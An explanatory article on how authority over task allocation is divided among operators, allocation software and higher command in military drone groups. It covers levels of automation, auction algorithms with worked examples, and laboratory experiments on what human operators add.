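# Human authority and higher command in task allocation for groups of military drones

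## Task allocation, operators and the chain of command

Task allocation is deciding which drone in a group does which task, and in what order. Someone has to divide the work among the drones, and divide it again when a battery runs down or priorities change. Armed forces increasingly give part of this job to software. The allocator, the software that computes the allocation, can run on a ground station or on board the drones. The operator is the person who directly supervises the group. Higher command is above the operator and consists of the commanders, their staffs and the information systems they use.

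The older arrangement needed many people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) noted in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that the Predator and the Shadow, two American military drones, each took a crew of two. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software agents for engineering and operations, cites a 2019 report by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that put the military baseline at one or more operators per vehicle. That ratio cannot hold for large groups, because a person giving inputs one at a time cannot keep choosing routes, resolving collisions and assigning objectives for a whole team. DARPA's CODE programme instead put one mission commander in charge of several cooperating aircraft, in trials that included lost communications and no GPS. Its OFFSET programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots.

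Task allocation for drone groups is now a subject of procurement as well as research. On 19 November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). An official on the programme said that it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". That could describe an operator who chooses every drone's task or one who only marks an area on a map and watches.

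### One mission, eight decisions

Suppose a brigade commander wants to know whether enemy vehicles are using two river crossings in a valley. One operator has six drones with cameras, two of them with thermal cameras as well. Real groups of this kind exist: Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters take off over snowy forest and relay footage to operators on the ground. The valley mission needs eight decisions, roughly in this order:

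1. The goal: what the commander wants to know, and by when.
2. The tasks: watch the north crossing, watch the south crossing, search the road between them, keep one drone high as a radio relay.
3. The priorities: which task goes undone if there are too few drones for all of them.
4. The assignment: which drone does each task. The thermal cameras are worth more at the crossing with tree cover.
5. The schedule: when each task starts, and which drone takes over when another has to recharge.
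6. The routes: how each drone gets there without hitting the others or entering closed airspace.
7. The identification: whether the warm shape on the road is an army truck, a tractor or an ambulance.
8. Any use of a weapon: in a pure surveillance mission the answer is no, but somebody still has to hold the decision, since the group may carry weapons or may report to a unit that does.

Only the fourth and fifth are task allocation in the strict sense. The others provide its inputs or follow from it. The sequence can also loop back, because a possible truck on the road creates a new task and the allocator has to compute the plan again (replanning).

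Different people or systems can have authority over each of the eight decisions. In the valley, the commander might set the goal, the operator might choose and rank the tasks, and the allocator might handle assignment, schedule and routes. An image analyst might then identify the vehicles, and a more senior officer might decide on the use of weapons. Another army with one operator and six drones could assign half of these decisions differently.

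Ukraine already uses a system with such a split to carry cargo. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on the map, software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month, though more drones or more practice could explain some or all of the increase. The eighth decision has also come up in practice. In a US trial that DefenseScoop (2026) reported, one operator commanded armed drones of three different types against targets.

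### Supervisory control and its three loops

One operator cannot fly six drones by hand at the same time. The alternative is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and steps in at intervals while a computer runs the process and sends back information about it. Cummings and colleagues observed that by 2007 every drone in the US military inventory worked this way to some degree.

They divide the control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost is flight, which keeps the aircraft stable from moment to moment. The next is navigation, which covers reaching waypoints, arriving on time, and avoiding no-fly zones and threats. The outermost is mission management, in which someone watches the sensor output and decides how to respond. A check on the health of the drone's own systems runs alongside these loops, and a busy operator tends to neglect it.

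If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, partly for physical reasons. A drone that cannot hold stable flight cannot follow a route, and a drone that is off its route is not above the crossing, so the commander gets no picture of the crossing even if the allocation was excellent. The outer loops also fail because the operator's attention is limited. Flying by hand uses most of it, and navigation and mission management must share the rest. Cummings and colleagues trace numerous Predator crashes to operators who attended to the wrong loop or had no attention left. The problem is worse with a group, because an operator who takes over one drone to rescue it more or less stops supervising the other five in the meantime.

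This is why designs for groups put one mission manager above many aircraft and leave flight and routine navigation to software. In every experiment that Cummings and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had automated the flight loop and saw no need to discuss it. Some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" the vehicle. The review treats this as a cultural problem, because the technology was available. The Ukrainian case suggests that manual control can still be useful at the end of a flight. Those drones take off one after another, which presumably staggers their final minutes so that the operator does not have to fly two at once.

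Flying is not on the list of eight decisions because software normally does it. Routes and arrival times belong to the navigation loop, and the other decisions belong to mission management, the outer loop. Software can now do some of the outer-loop reasoning that, according to the 2007 account, "in general cannot be performed by automation". In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one may be on fire. The software plans a mission for several drones, makes a first attempt at identification, and returns the locations of incidents with the camera frames that show them. The scaling tests used one to five drones, and reconnaissance of burning houses is very different from operating in a contested valley. Still, designers can no longer assume that the outer loop will stay with people because nothing else can do the work, so keeping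 it with people has to be a choice.

### Levels of automation, approval and veto

People can hand a decision to software to varying degrees. The best-known scale for this has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers can share remote control of undersea vehicles. Cummings and colleagues compress it into six levels.

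| Step | Original levels | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| II | 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses one |
| III | 3 | Offers a narrower selection | Chooses one |
| IV | 4 and 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out after approval | Approves or refuses |
| V | 6 | Suggests one option and carries it out when a set time runs out | Can veto it within that time |
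| VI | 7 to 10 | Decides and acts | Takes no part in the decision |

Steps IV and V matter most for allocation. Suppose one of the six drones fails and the allocator computes a new assignment for the other five. At step IV, the new plan takes effect only if the operator agrees to it. This is approval mode, which the literature calls management by consent. At step V, called veto mode or management by exception, the plan takes effect unless the operator stops it within a set time.

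The two modes can show the operator the same plan, but they differ when the operator does nothing, perhaps because another drone needs attention or the link has dropped. Approval mode then keeps the old plan, while veto mode puts the new one into effect. Which outcome is safer depends on the decision. Waiting for approval to move a camera may mean missing a truck, but nobody can take back a weapon fired without approval. Operators may also have very little time to veto (crews of the US Patriot air-defence system in Iraq had about 15 seconds). Experiments that compare the two modes do not all favour the same one.

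When Cummings and colleagues reduced the scale to six steps, they merged levels 7 to 10 because the person can take no action in any of them. The merger removes the differences in what the person learns afterwards. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) lists the original levels in full. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator. At level 8 it informs the operator on request, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the operator altogether. These differences may matter little to an operator who only wants the drones in the right place, but they will matter a good deal to a headquarters that has to keep other aircraft clear of them.

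Each function in a system should have its own level on this scale. In the valley mission, the goal may be at step I, the choice of tasks at III, the assignment at V, the routes at VI and any use of a weapon at I, and an average would describe none of them. Cummings and colleagues also gave each loop its own level when they compared experiments. For one study of operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles, they put flight and navigation at step VI and mission management at step IV. They warn that these levels are approximate, since they assigned them afterwards to studies with other aims.

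Bae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, divide the work more finely. They draw five functions from the way a team of people shares a job: breaking the mission into tasks (A), checking who can do what (B), allocating the tasks (C), ordering them (D) and reallocating when tasks appear or remain (E). They score each function 1 if a human controls it, 2 if a human monitors it and 3 if no human takes part. In their worked example, a person at a ground station divides the mission into tasks and checks which vehicles suit them. The vehicles then allocate the tasks among themselves with an auction algorithm and set their own order, and a person monitors the reallocation when new tasks appear. The result is A1-B1-C3-D3-E2, one of 243 possible codes. Eight decisions on a six-step scale would allow about 1.7 million combinations.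 Most of those would be absurd, but the count gives some idea of how much a single number leaves unspecified.

Bae and colleagues interpret the 1s and the 2 in their code as places where the technology should improve. That does not follow from the classification, because a commander may deliberately leave the choice of tasks to humans, in which case A1 is a correct setting.

Other critics object to the idea of levels itself. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as saying that levels of autonomy had been "unproductive" as a basis for planning development. Atyabi and colleagues applied three other measures of autonomy to three imaginary underwater vehicles, one fully autonomous, one partly autonomous and one under complete human control. One measure gave all three the same score because it records what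 a vehicle can do and ignores whether the ability comes from the machine or its human operator, which is the information a question about authority depends on. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) offers a more usable approach. It points out that some machines combine functions with different levels of autonomy, and that the level can change between observing a situation and acting on it. The Sheridan and Verplank scale is probably still usable despite these criticisms, provided that people apply it to one decision at a time.

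### The operator's own superiors

The operator also answers to a commander. The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control, or C2, as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over the forces under that commander. The term also covers the systems that support this work. Under this doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for how subordinates use it. The commander also issues an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result, to guide subordinates when the plan fails. According to the manual, it should be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. In the valley it might be "know by dawn which crossing is clear, so that the battalion can choose its road". If fog then hides the north crossing, an operator who knows the intent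 can send a drone to look at the approach road instead, without asking anyone. An allocator that works from a list of tasks and priorities cannot do the same until a person or another program has turned the intent into new tasks.

Anyone who designs or commands such a group therefore has to settle two questions. The first is whether a person or the allocator makes each of the eight decisions, and at which step of the scale. The second is how many of those decisions need data or permission from higher command before they take effect. The connection to higher command is tight if many do and loose if few do.

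The operator's control over task allocation can vary independently of higher command's control. An operator may approve every assignment by hand without needing permission from brigade, while a fully automatic allocator may be unable to move any drone until a headquarters system releases the airspace. The U.S. Army expects commanders to adjust the degree of control to the situation, with tighter control for the landing phase of an air assault, where many units must coordinate closely, and looser control for a pursuit. But the Army wrote that advice for human subordinates, whose judgement a commander comes to know through training and shared experience, and it is not obvious how far it applies to an allocator.

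## How the allocation software works and where people can steer it

An allocator can only compare plans that someone has turned into numbers. For the valley mission it needs a list of tasks, a list of drones and a score for every pairing of the two. Most researchers state the problem in much the same way, and Ponda, Redding and colleagues (2010), in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, give a typical version. Slightly simplified, it is:

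Maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, subject to:

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ L for every drone i
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task j
- xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1

Here cᵢⱼ is the score for drone i doing task j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan gives task j to drone i and 0 otherwise. The sum to be maximised is the objective function, which the allocator uses to compare plans. The first constraint limits each drone to L tasks, and the second keeps two drones from getting the same task.

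Most of the human judgement in an allocation is already inside the scores. Ponda and colleagues use a score of roughly this form:

cᵢⱼ = Rⱼ e^(−λ(t − t₀)) − Fᵢ Dᵢⱼ

Rⱼ is the value of the task, through which a person's priorities enter the score. The exponential term reduces that value the later the drone arrives (t) after the task's start time (t₀), and λ sets how fast. The last term is a fuel penalty, calculated as a rate per metre multiplied by a distance. The value is zero outside the task's time window. A drone that cannot do the task, such as one with an ordinary camera at a crossing hidden under trees, bids zero. When a drone can take several tasks, its arrival time at each one depends on the tasks before it, so the scores change with the order of the route.

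Other designers optimise for different goals. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, rank plans first by how many tasks the group can do before their deadlines, then by how early the drones arrive. *UAV-SwarmAgent* keeps the longest single route as short as it can, because the mission ends when the last drone lands. A designer usually chooses the goal long before an operator sees a plan.

A small example is enough to show most of what follows. Three drones, A, B and C, can each do one of three survey tasks, P, Q and R, with these scores:

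| Drone | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 6 |

There are six ways to give each drone one task. The best sends A to Q, B to P and C to R, and scores 8 + 8 + 6 = 22. The runner-up sends A to P, B to Q and C to R, and scores 20. The other four score between 12 and 16. A is the best drone for P and still goes to Q in the best plan, because moving A from P to Q costs one point and lets B gain three. (Under Liu and Zhang's first criterion all six plans would tie, since each of them completes three tasks.)

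### Central solvers and auctions

A central solver collects all the scores on one computer and searches for the plan with the highest total. If each drone gets one task, ten drones and ten tasks allow 3.6 million plans, but good methods find the best one quickly without checking them all, even for large fleets. When each drone flies a sequence of tasks, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

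In *HECTOR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared planners in a simulation of 80 ground and air robots with 30 tasks, which broke down into 450 subtasks. A complete mixed-integer program, the standard exact formulation, solves the whole problem at once. It took 90 seconds on average to produce a plan and 144 seconds at worst. New missions arrived about every half minute, so such a plan would often be out of date by the time it was ready. The paper's own planner, which first forms teams and then assigns robots within them, took about half a second. A greedy planner that gave each team one task at a time took 0.31 seconds, but the average mission then took 116 seconds to complete, against 35 with the team-based planner.

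The alternative is an auction, in which each drone computes its own scores and broadcasts bids, and the highest bidder gets the task. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues chose an auction for OPS-USERS, a system in which one operator supervises a few air and surface vehicles. The vehicles can repair a plan among themselves without waiting for the ground station, they can carry on if their link to it drops, and no single vehicle plans for all the others. The vehicles also need to exchange very little data, because each bid sums up a vehicle's position and route in one number. With four vehicles and ten tasks, planning took less than a second.

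However, no computer in the group compares whole plans, so the group can miss the best one. In the example, a greedy auction gives P to A, the highest bidder at 9, then R to C at 6, and leaves Q for B at 5. The total is 20, two points less than the best plan.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm, step by step

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the best-known auction of this kind. Researchers still modify it and compare new methods against it in 2026. Each drone keeps a bundle, which is the list of tasks it currently plans to do. It also records the highest bid it has received for each task and which drone made that bid. The algorithm repeats the following steps.

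1. Bundle building. The drone works out, for each task, how much its own total score would rise if it put that task at the best point in its route. This rise is the marginal gain, and it is the drone's bid. The drone skips any task for which another drone has already bid more, adds the task with the highest remaining gain, and continues until its bundle is full or nothing is left to win.
2. Exchange. The drone sends its record of winning bids to its neighbours, meaning the drones within radio range. They combine it with their own records and pass on the result, so a bid can cross the group in several hops.
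3. Conflict resolution. If two drones have claimed the same task, the higher bid keeps it. The loser drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later gains for a route that included the lost task.
4. Repetition. Drones that have lost tasks build their bundles again, and the process ends when the records stop changing.

In the example, each bundle holds one task. A first bids 9 for P, B bids 8 for P, and C bids 6 for R. After the exchange, A keeps P with the higher bid, and B has to choose again. R would give B 4 points, less than C's bid of 6, so B bids 5 for Q, unopposed. The next exchange changes nothing, and the auction ends with a total of 20 points.

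The algorithm cannot get from that plan to the better one, which has a total value of 22. A's bid of 9 for P does not show that A would be almost as useful at Q. The better plan requires A to give up a task it has won so that B can have it, and the algorithm has no step for that.

### What the algorithm guarantees, and on what conditions

Choi and colleagues proved that the auction ends with no task assigned twice and that its score is always at least a certain fraction of the best possible score. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives that fraction as 50%. Ponda and colleagues also state that the maximum number of rounds is the number of tasks or the fleet's total capacity, whichever is larger, multiplied by the number of hops between the two most distant drones. If A, B and C can only communicate in a chain, the maximum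 is 3 × 2 = 6 rounds.

The example reaches 91% of the best total, well above the 50% floor. Results near 50% require an unlucky pattern of scores. Suppose A scores 10 at the first task and 9.9 at the second, while B scores 9.9 at the first and 0 at the second. The auction sends A to the first task, for a total of 10 points. The best plan sends A to the second task and B to the first, for a total of 19.8.

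These guarantees depend on diminishing marginal gain, which means that adding a task to a drone's route must never make another task more valuable to that drone. Subtracting the fuel a drone would actually use from a task's value violates this rule. If two crossings are next to each other and far from the base, the second takes almost no extra fuel once the drone is flying to the first, so its marginal gain goes up. Ponda and colleagues avoided the problem by basing each task's fuel penalty on its distance from the drone's starting position instead of the distance the drone would actually fly. In their simulations, the resulting assignments were just as efficient. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) handles the same problem in satellites by adjusting the bids, a step it calls warping, to keep the agreement process stable.

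The value of one military task often depends on another. A radio relay above the valley is useful only if another drone works beyond the hills, and a second look at a suspected truck is worth more some minutes after the first. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues extended the algorithm to tasks whose value depends on whether the plan includes another task or on when they happen relative to others. The 2025 survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant that drops the rule of one drone per task to handle tasks that need several robots at once.

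Choi and colleagues also showed that the drones end up without conflicts even if their pictures of the situation differ. However, the drones can all agree on the wrong winner, because a drone with a wrong estimate of its own position can submit a high bid for a task it is badly placed to do. The 50% floor also refers only to the scores that the allocator received, so if an operator has given the highest value to the wrong crossing, the floor is based on that mistaken value.

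### When the network splits

The drones also have to receive each other's bids. If a ridge blocks communication between two halves of the group, each half can run its own auction and reach agreement, and both may send a drone to the same task.

Ponda and colleagues compared three ways to deal with this. In the first, every vehicle could bid on every task and nobody intervened. In the second, a mission control centre gave each task to the closest suitable vehicle every time the plan was updated, and each half then auctioned only the tasks given to its own members. In the third, the centre did this only once for each new task, when it appeared. They tested all three indoors with three quadrotors and three ground vehicles whose radio range was a tenth of the size of the area.

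| Method | Tasks completed | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 22 | 111 |
| Centre redistributes all tasks at every replanning | 37 | 63 |
| Centre places each new task once | 34 | 72 |

Without intervention, the group used the most fuel for the least work, because several vehicles travelled to the same task when only one of them could do it. In simulations with twelve vehicles, the difference between the methods disappeared once the radio range reached about 30% of the size of the area. Placing each task once seems the better of the two remedies, since it needs far less communication for almost the same result. But both require a mission control centre that can still reach the vehicles and has up-to-date information about them. That is plausible if the drones have a long-range link to the ground and only short-range links to each other, but not if jamming has cut both kinds of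 link.

Liu and Zhang did without the centre. They simulated ten drones making thirty urgent deliveries after a disaster, with a radio range of 250 metres. With full links, the bundle algorithm completed 82% of the tasks that were physically possible. When the drones negotiated once at the start, over whatever links they happened to have, and then stuck to the plan, the figure fell to 59%. Repeating the auction during the flight brought it back up to 71%, but tasks then changed hands a median of 660 times per run. (The count is somewhat inflated, because a drone that loses one task also releases the later ones in its bundle.)

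Their own method completed 79% of tasks, with a median of 19 changes. It lowers the score of tasks far from a drone's starting area, stops drones from taking over a task that another has begun or is about to reach, and flags neglected tasks near their deadline. A much cruder rule completed 72%. It assigned each drone the tasks nearest its starting position and let it help with urgent tasks elsewhere once it had finished its own. These simulated drones never ran out of battery and had the full list of initial tasks from the start, so real groups would probably do worse.

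The number of changes may matter as much to an operator as the completion rate. An operator can read territories on a map but can't supervise a list of assignments that changes hundreds of times in about twenty minutes. A split also limits what the operator can change. If an order to drop a task reaches only half of the group, the other half may keep flying towards that task.

### Five human inputs and their effects

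A person can intervene in the assignment problem by deleting a task, fixing a drone to a task, changing a task's priority, rejecting a plan or approving it. The table shows the effect of each action separately on the example, starting from the best plan and assuming a solver that always finds the highest total.

| Human input | Change in the formula | Resulting plan | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
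| Delete task P | The scores for P disappear | A to Q, C to R, B free | 14 |
| Fix C to P | The plan must contain the pair C-P | A to Q, B to R, C to P | 16 |
| Double the value of P | All scores for P × 2 | Unchanged: A to Q, B to P, C to R | 30, against 29 for the runner-up |
| Quadruple the value of P | All scores for P × 4 | A to P, B to Q, C to R | 47, against 46 for the old plan |
| Reject the best plan | That one combination is out | A to P, B to Q, C to R | 20 |
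| Approve the best plan | None | Unchanged: A to Q, B to P, C to R | 22 |

If the operator deletes P, no drone goes there, as the operator expects. But B then has no work, and something has to determine what it does next. In OPS-USERS, the operator chooses before the mission whether a vehicle with spare time waits near its last task or searches for new targets.

The fixed assignment is just as certain for the pair it names, so C will go to P. The total drops by six points, partly because B, which the operator did not mention, has to leave P for R, where it is worth 4 instead of 8. It would be useful for a display to show the drop in the total before the operator confirms. The loss may still be worth accepting, for example if C carries a sensor that the scores leave out.

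Priorities are much harder to use. If the value of P is multiplied by k, the old plan scores 8k + 14 and the alternative scores 9k + 11, so the software switches plans only when k exceeds 3. An operator who doubles the priority of P sees no change and may well conclude that the control is broken. Quadrupling it makes two drones swap places. P already had a drone, so the higher priority only replaces B with A, which by the original scores gains one point at P and loses three at Q. In a problem of this form, raising the priority cannot get P done sooner or assign two drones to it.

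A rejection doesn't specify what the operator objected to. If the objection was to sending C to R, the operator would have to reject the runner-up too before C was reassigned, because that plan also sends C to R. Approval only lets the plan take effect, without changing it. Whether it adds any safety depends on how often the operator would notice a bad plan.

The results also depend on the allocator. Deleting P or fixing C to P gives the same outcome under the greedy auction as under the exact solver. Raising P's priority by any amount has no effect on the auction, because A already holds P there. Lowering it by a fifth makes A prefer Q (8 points) to P (7.2), so B takes P and the auction produces the plan worth 22 by the original scores. The operator thus gets the best drones for all three tasks by marking one of them as less important. Fixing A to Q would have had the same result and been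 far easier to explain. Rejecting the plan without changing anything else may achieve nothing, since an auction with the same inputs and links will normally produce the same plan again.

Operators' inputs differ in how predictable their effects are. Deletions and fixed assignments change the plan directly, so operators can be sure of the change they specify, but not of its side effects. A priority changes the scores, and its effect depends on the margin between the best plan and the next one, which operators rarely see. Designers who want people to steer by priorities should probably show that margin or let them preview a change.

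### What operators can inspect and change in practice

OPS-USERS lets operators try changes before adopting them. The drones run the bundle algorithm on board, and a central copy of the planner runs on the ground to test changes. When the operator drags a task into the plan, the ground planner computes a new schedule. If the task does not fit because of time, fuel or higher-priority tasks, it drops back out of the plan. The screen shows the current schedule, the software's proposal and the operator's own version side by side, with the area each would search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks each would complete.

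The operator approves a set of tasks but cannot choose which vehicle does each one, because the software assigns them. The operator must approve each new plan before the ground station releases its tasks to the vehicles, but the vehicles may then swap tasks among themselves. On the six-step scale, the choice of tasks is at step IV and the assignment at step VI, even though the operator presses one button to approve what looks like a single plan. Cummings and colleagues wanted this division to keep the operator's workload low and save attention for decisions that need knowledge of the situation.

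HECTOR gives the operator more direct control, with options to add or cancel missions, change a deadline or priority, and lock particular robots to a mission or forbid them to join it. In a simulated run with 80 robots, the operator raised the priority of one task and at the same time assigned ten robots of a certain type to another. There were too few robots of that type to carry out both orders, so the software displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose one. The operator chose the priority change. If the software had picked an order without telling the operator, the operator would have had a false idea of the plan. Replanning does not interrupt a team in the middle of a task, so a new priority may have to wait until that team finishes.

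Several systems from 2026 run a language model before the allocator. *UAV-SwarmAgent* uses one to choose up to 15 points worth inspecting on a map, then divides them among the drones by a fixed rule. The rule takes the points farthest from the base first and gives each to the drone whose round trip stays shortest. The developers kept the model out of this step because, in a prototype, one model rescaled the coordinates without notice and shifted every route.

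An operator could therefore check the division of work with a ruler, but the choice of places is uncertain. The software shows the chosen points on a map before the drones leave. Of 255 missions, 11 failed, and in 5 of those no point was near the incident. A person looking at the map might have noticed a house without a point, though nobody has tested this with real operators. Operators have more to check after the flight, because a typical mission returned 37 images and many of them did not show the incident.

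*Towards Efficient Low Altitude Sensing* (2026) goes further and uses a trained neural network for the allocation as well. A language model turns the request into a graph of tasks and their dependencies, and the network matches the tasks to drones. A person can in principle read both the graph and the assignment, but there is no table of scores showing that A was worth 9 at P and 8 at Q. Deleting a task should still be straightforward, since it only has to be removed from the graph. A priority would be one input among many, and nobody could work out a threshold like the factor of three above by hand. The operator would have to rerun the network with different values to find it. That makes a "what if" function more important for learned allocators than for older ones.

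Some designs are in between. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* describes a version of the bundle algorithm that uses a neural network to build the bundles but keeps the bidding on individual tasks. People can still see what each drone bid, but not why. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) includes a version that places the bundle algorithm inside a behaviour tree, a fixed hierarchy of rules for what a robot does next. An engineer can read these rules without running them. If a robot has no task, or has just lost or finished one, it moves to the branch that starts a new round of bidding.

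*Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) uses a simulated surveillance benchmark in which a learned policy assigns robots to tasks and a few human operators to robots. Each operator controls at most one robot at a time, works better with some types than with others, and gets tired. Robots without an operator continue on their own. An operator in such a system may fully control a robot without having any say in which robot they are assigned.

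## Which decisions improve when people take part

The controls described above are worth having only if operators produce better results with them than the software produces alone. Three laboratory experiments published between 2012 and 2015 tested this with simulated vehicles. In one, operators could add tasks; in another, they could change priorities during the mission; and in the third, they assigned drones by hand. At least some people clearly improved the choice of tasks, but people did not measurably improve the scheduling of tracking. Whether they improved priorities and assignment depends on what counts as an improvement.

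### Adding tasks: the OPS-USERS experiment

Cummings and colleagues gave each operator four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing drone, a fixed-wing drone, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The mission was to find moving targets, keep track of the hostile and unknown ones, and destroy the hostile ones. Within the arrangement described earlier, in which the operator approves tasks and the vehicles share them out, each kind of task had its own division of labour:

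| Task | What the operator does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Can add a search task anywhere, with a priority and a time window | Assigns the vehicles, plans their paths, and searches on its own when a vehicle has spare time |
| Track | Classifies each new target and gives it a priority | Calculates when a vehicle must return before the target's position becomes too uncertain |
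| Destroy | Confirms that the target is hostile and approves the launch | Brings the armed drone into position and keeps it there |
| Refuel | Nothing | Schedules every return to base |

Each vehicle's software planned its search path only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. The vehicle could therefore search nearby ground well but never reach a distant corner of the map. An operator who noticed the gap could place a search task there. A chat window connected the operator to a simulated command centre, which sent permission to fire, changes in target priority and requests for status reports.

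Thirty-one people trained for about half an hour and then completed three ten-minute missions. The system prompted them to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, with a different interval in each mission. Only nine people consistently reviewed the plans when prompted, and the published comparison uses only these nine, the "collaborators". They changed about 30% of the software's proposed plans.

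For comparison, one person played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This operator opened every new plan when prompted, accepted it unchanged and never added a search task unprompted.

| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more at 30 and 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
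| Time that targets stayed tracked | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No measurable difference |

The collaborators were not overworked. Their utilisation, the share of mission time in which an operator is busy with a task, averaged 44%.

The most informative result is the one at 120 seconds, where the collaborators found more targets than the obedient operator even though their vehicles covered the same amount of ground. The collaborators must have searched better places, or returned to the same places at better times. The software mapped likely positions as if a hidden target were about equally likely to move into any adjacent open square, but the simulated targets followed fixed paths. A person who had seen a few of them move could probably make a better guess.

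### How much of the gain came from people

The 50% figure describes only the nine collaborators among the 31 participants. The other 22 ignored the new plans or reviewed only some of them, and performed significantly worse. Cummings and colleagues did not compare these 22 with the obedient operator in this analysis, so the average participant may have added much less than the collaborators, or nothing. An earlier analysis of the same participants found that operators who refuse to work with the software can make the whole system perform worse.

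The selection still has some merit, because an armed force can choose its operators and train them to review plans. The nine may therefore resemble a working crew more than the full 31 would. The experiment shows what people can add under good conditions, but not what an army would gain from operators it had not selected or trained.

The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. The collaborators could change the proposed plans and add search tasks on their own initiative, while the obedient operator never did either. The experiment can't show which of these caused the gains. The search tasks seem the likelier cause, since the gains appeared only in searching, but a third group that added search tasks and accepted every plan would have settled the question.

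Some of the gain may also have come from correcting the objective function. Vehicles searched on their own only in the time left between tasks. Frequent replanning released new tracking and strike tasks sooner and left less time for searching, which is probably why the obedient operator's vehicles covered the least ground at short replanning intervals. A search task from an operator went into the plan and competed with the tracking tasks. Software that created such tasks itself could achieve part of the same effect without an operator.

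A planner that looked further ahead would also help, but faster computers alone would not extend its planning much. The experiment ran on a Pentium 4 desktop. If a vehicle has four choices at every waypoint, a computer a thousand times faster than that could plan only about five waypoints further.

Cummings and colleagues also recommend that people identify the targets, because a mistake would have severe consequences and automatic recognition was still poor. They list destroying hostile targets among the tasks that benefited from collaboration, although their measurements show no difference there. A person approved the weapon in both conditions, so the comparison could not show how much that approval helped. The reasons for keeping people in these two decisions may be good, but they don't come from this experiment.

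### Changing the objective function during a mission

The collaborators could change the list of tasks but not the formula that ranked the plans. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), rebuilt the same simulation so that operators could change the formula too. They offered five quantities: area covered, search tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel saved. Selecting a quantity gave it a weight of 1.0 in the planner's score, and deselecting it reduced the weight to 0.05. (For the destruction of targets it fell to zero, so that the planner would not schedule strikes that the operator had not asked for.)

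The weights could change only by a factor of 20. This keeps operators from doubling a priority and seeing no effect, but it also prevents them from making finer adjustments.

Thirty people took part, mostly students, and only one had military experience. Ten had the original fixed weights, ten could select one quantity at a time, and ten could select any combination. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions with four vehicles and ten hidden targets. The orders stayed the same in one mission, while in the other participants received new rules of engagement every five minutes. The study used that term for instructions on both priorities and the use of force. The first instructions were to search widely and destroy nothing, followed by orders to search two particular quadrants, then to track closely, and finally to destroy all hostile targets.

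Overall performance did not differ significantly between the three interfaces. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a thesis on the same experiment, gives the averages:

| Measure | Fixed weights | One quantity at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, constant orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
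| Questions about the mission answered correctly, constant orders | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly, changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly reclassified, constant orders | 40% | 63% | 65% |
| Unknown targets correctly reclassified, changing orders | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Time to answer a message after 4 minutes, changing orders | 21.8 s | 8.9 s | 8.8 s |
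| Time to answer a message after 18 minutes, changing orders | 11.5 s | 10.2 s | 6.2 s |
| Operators who destroyed a target against orders | 0 | 3 | 0 |

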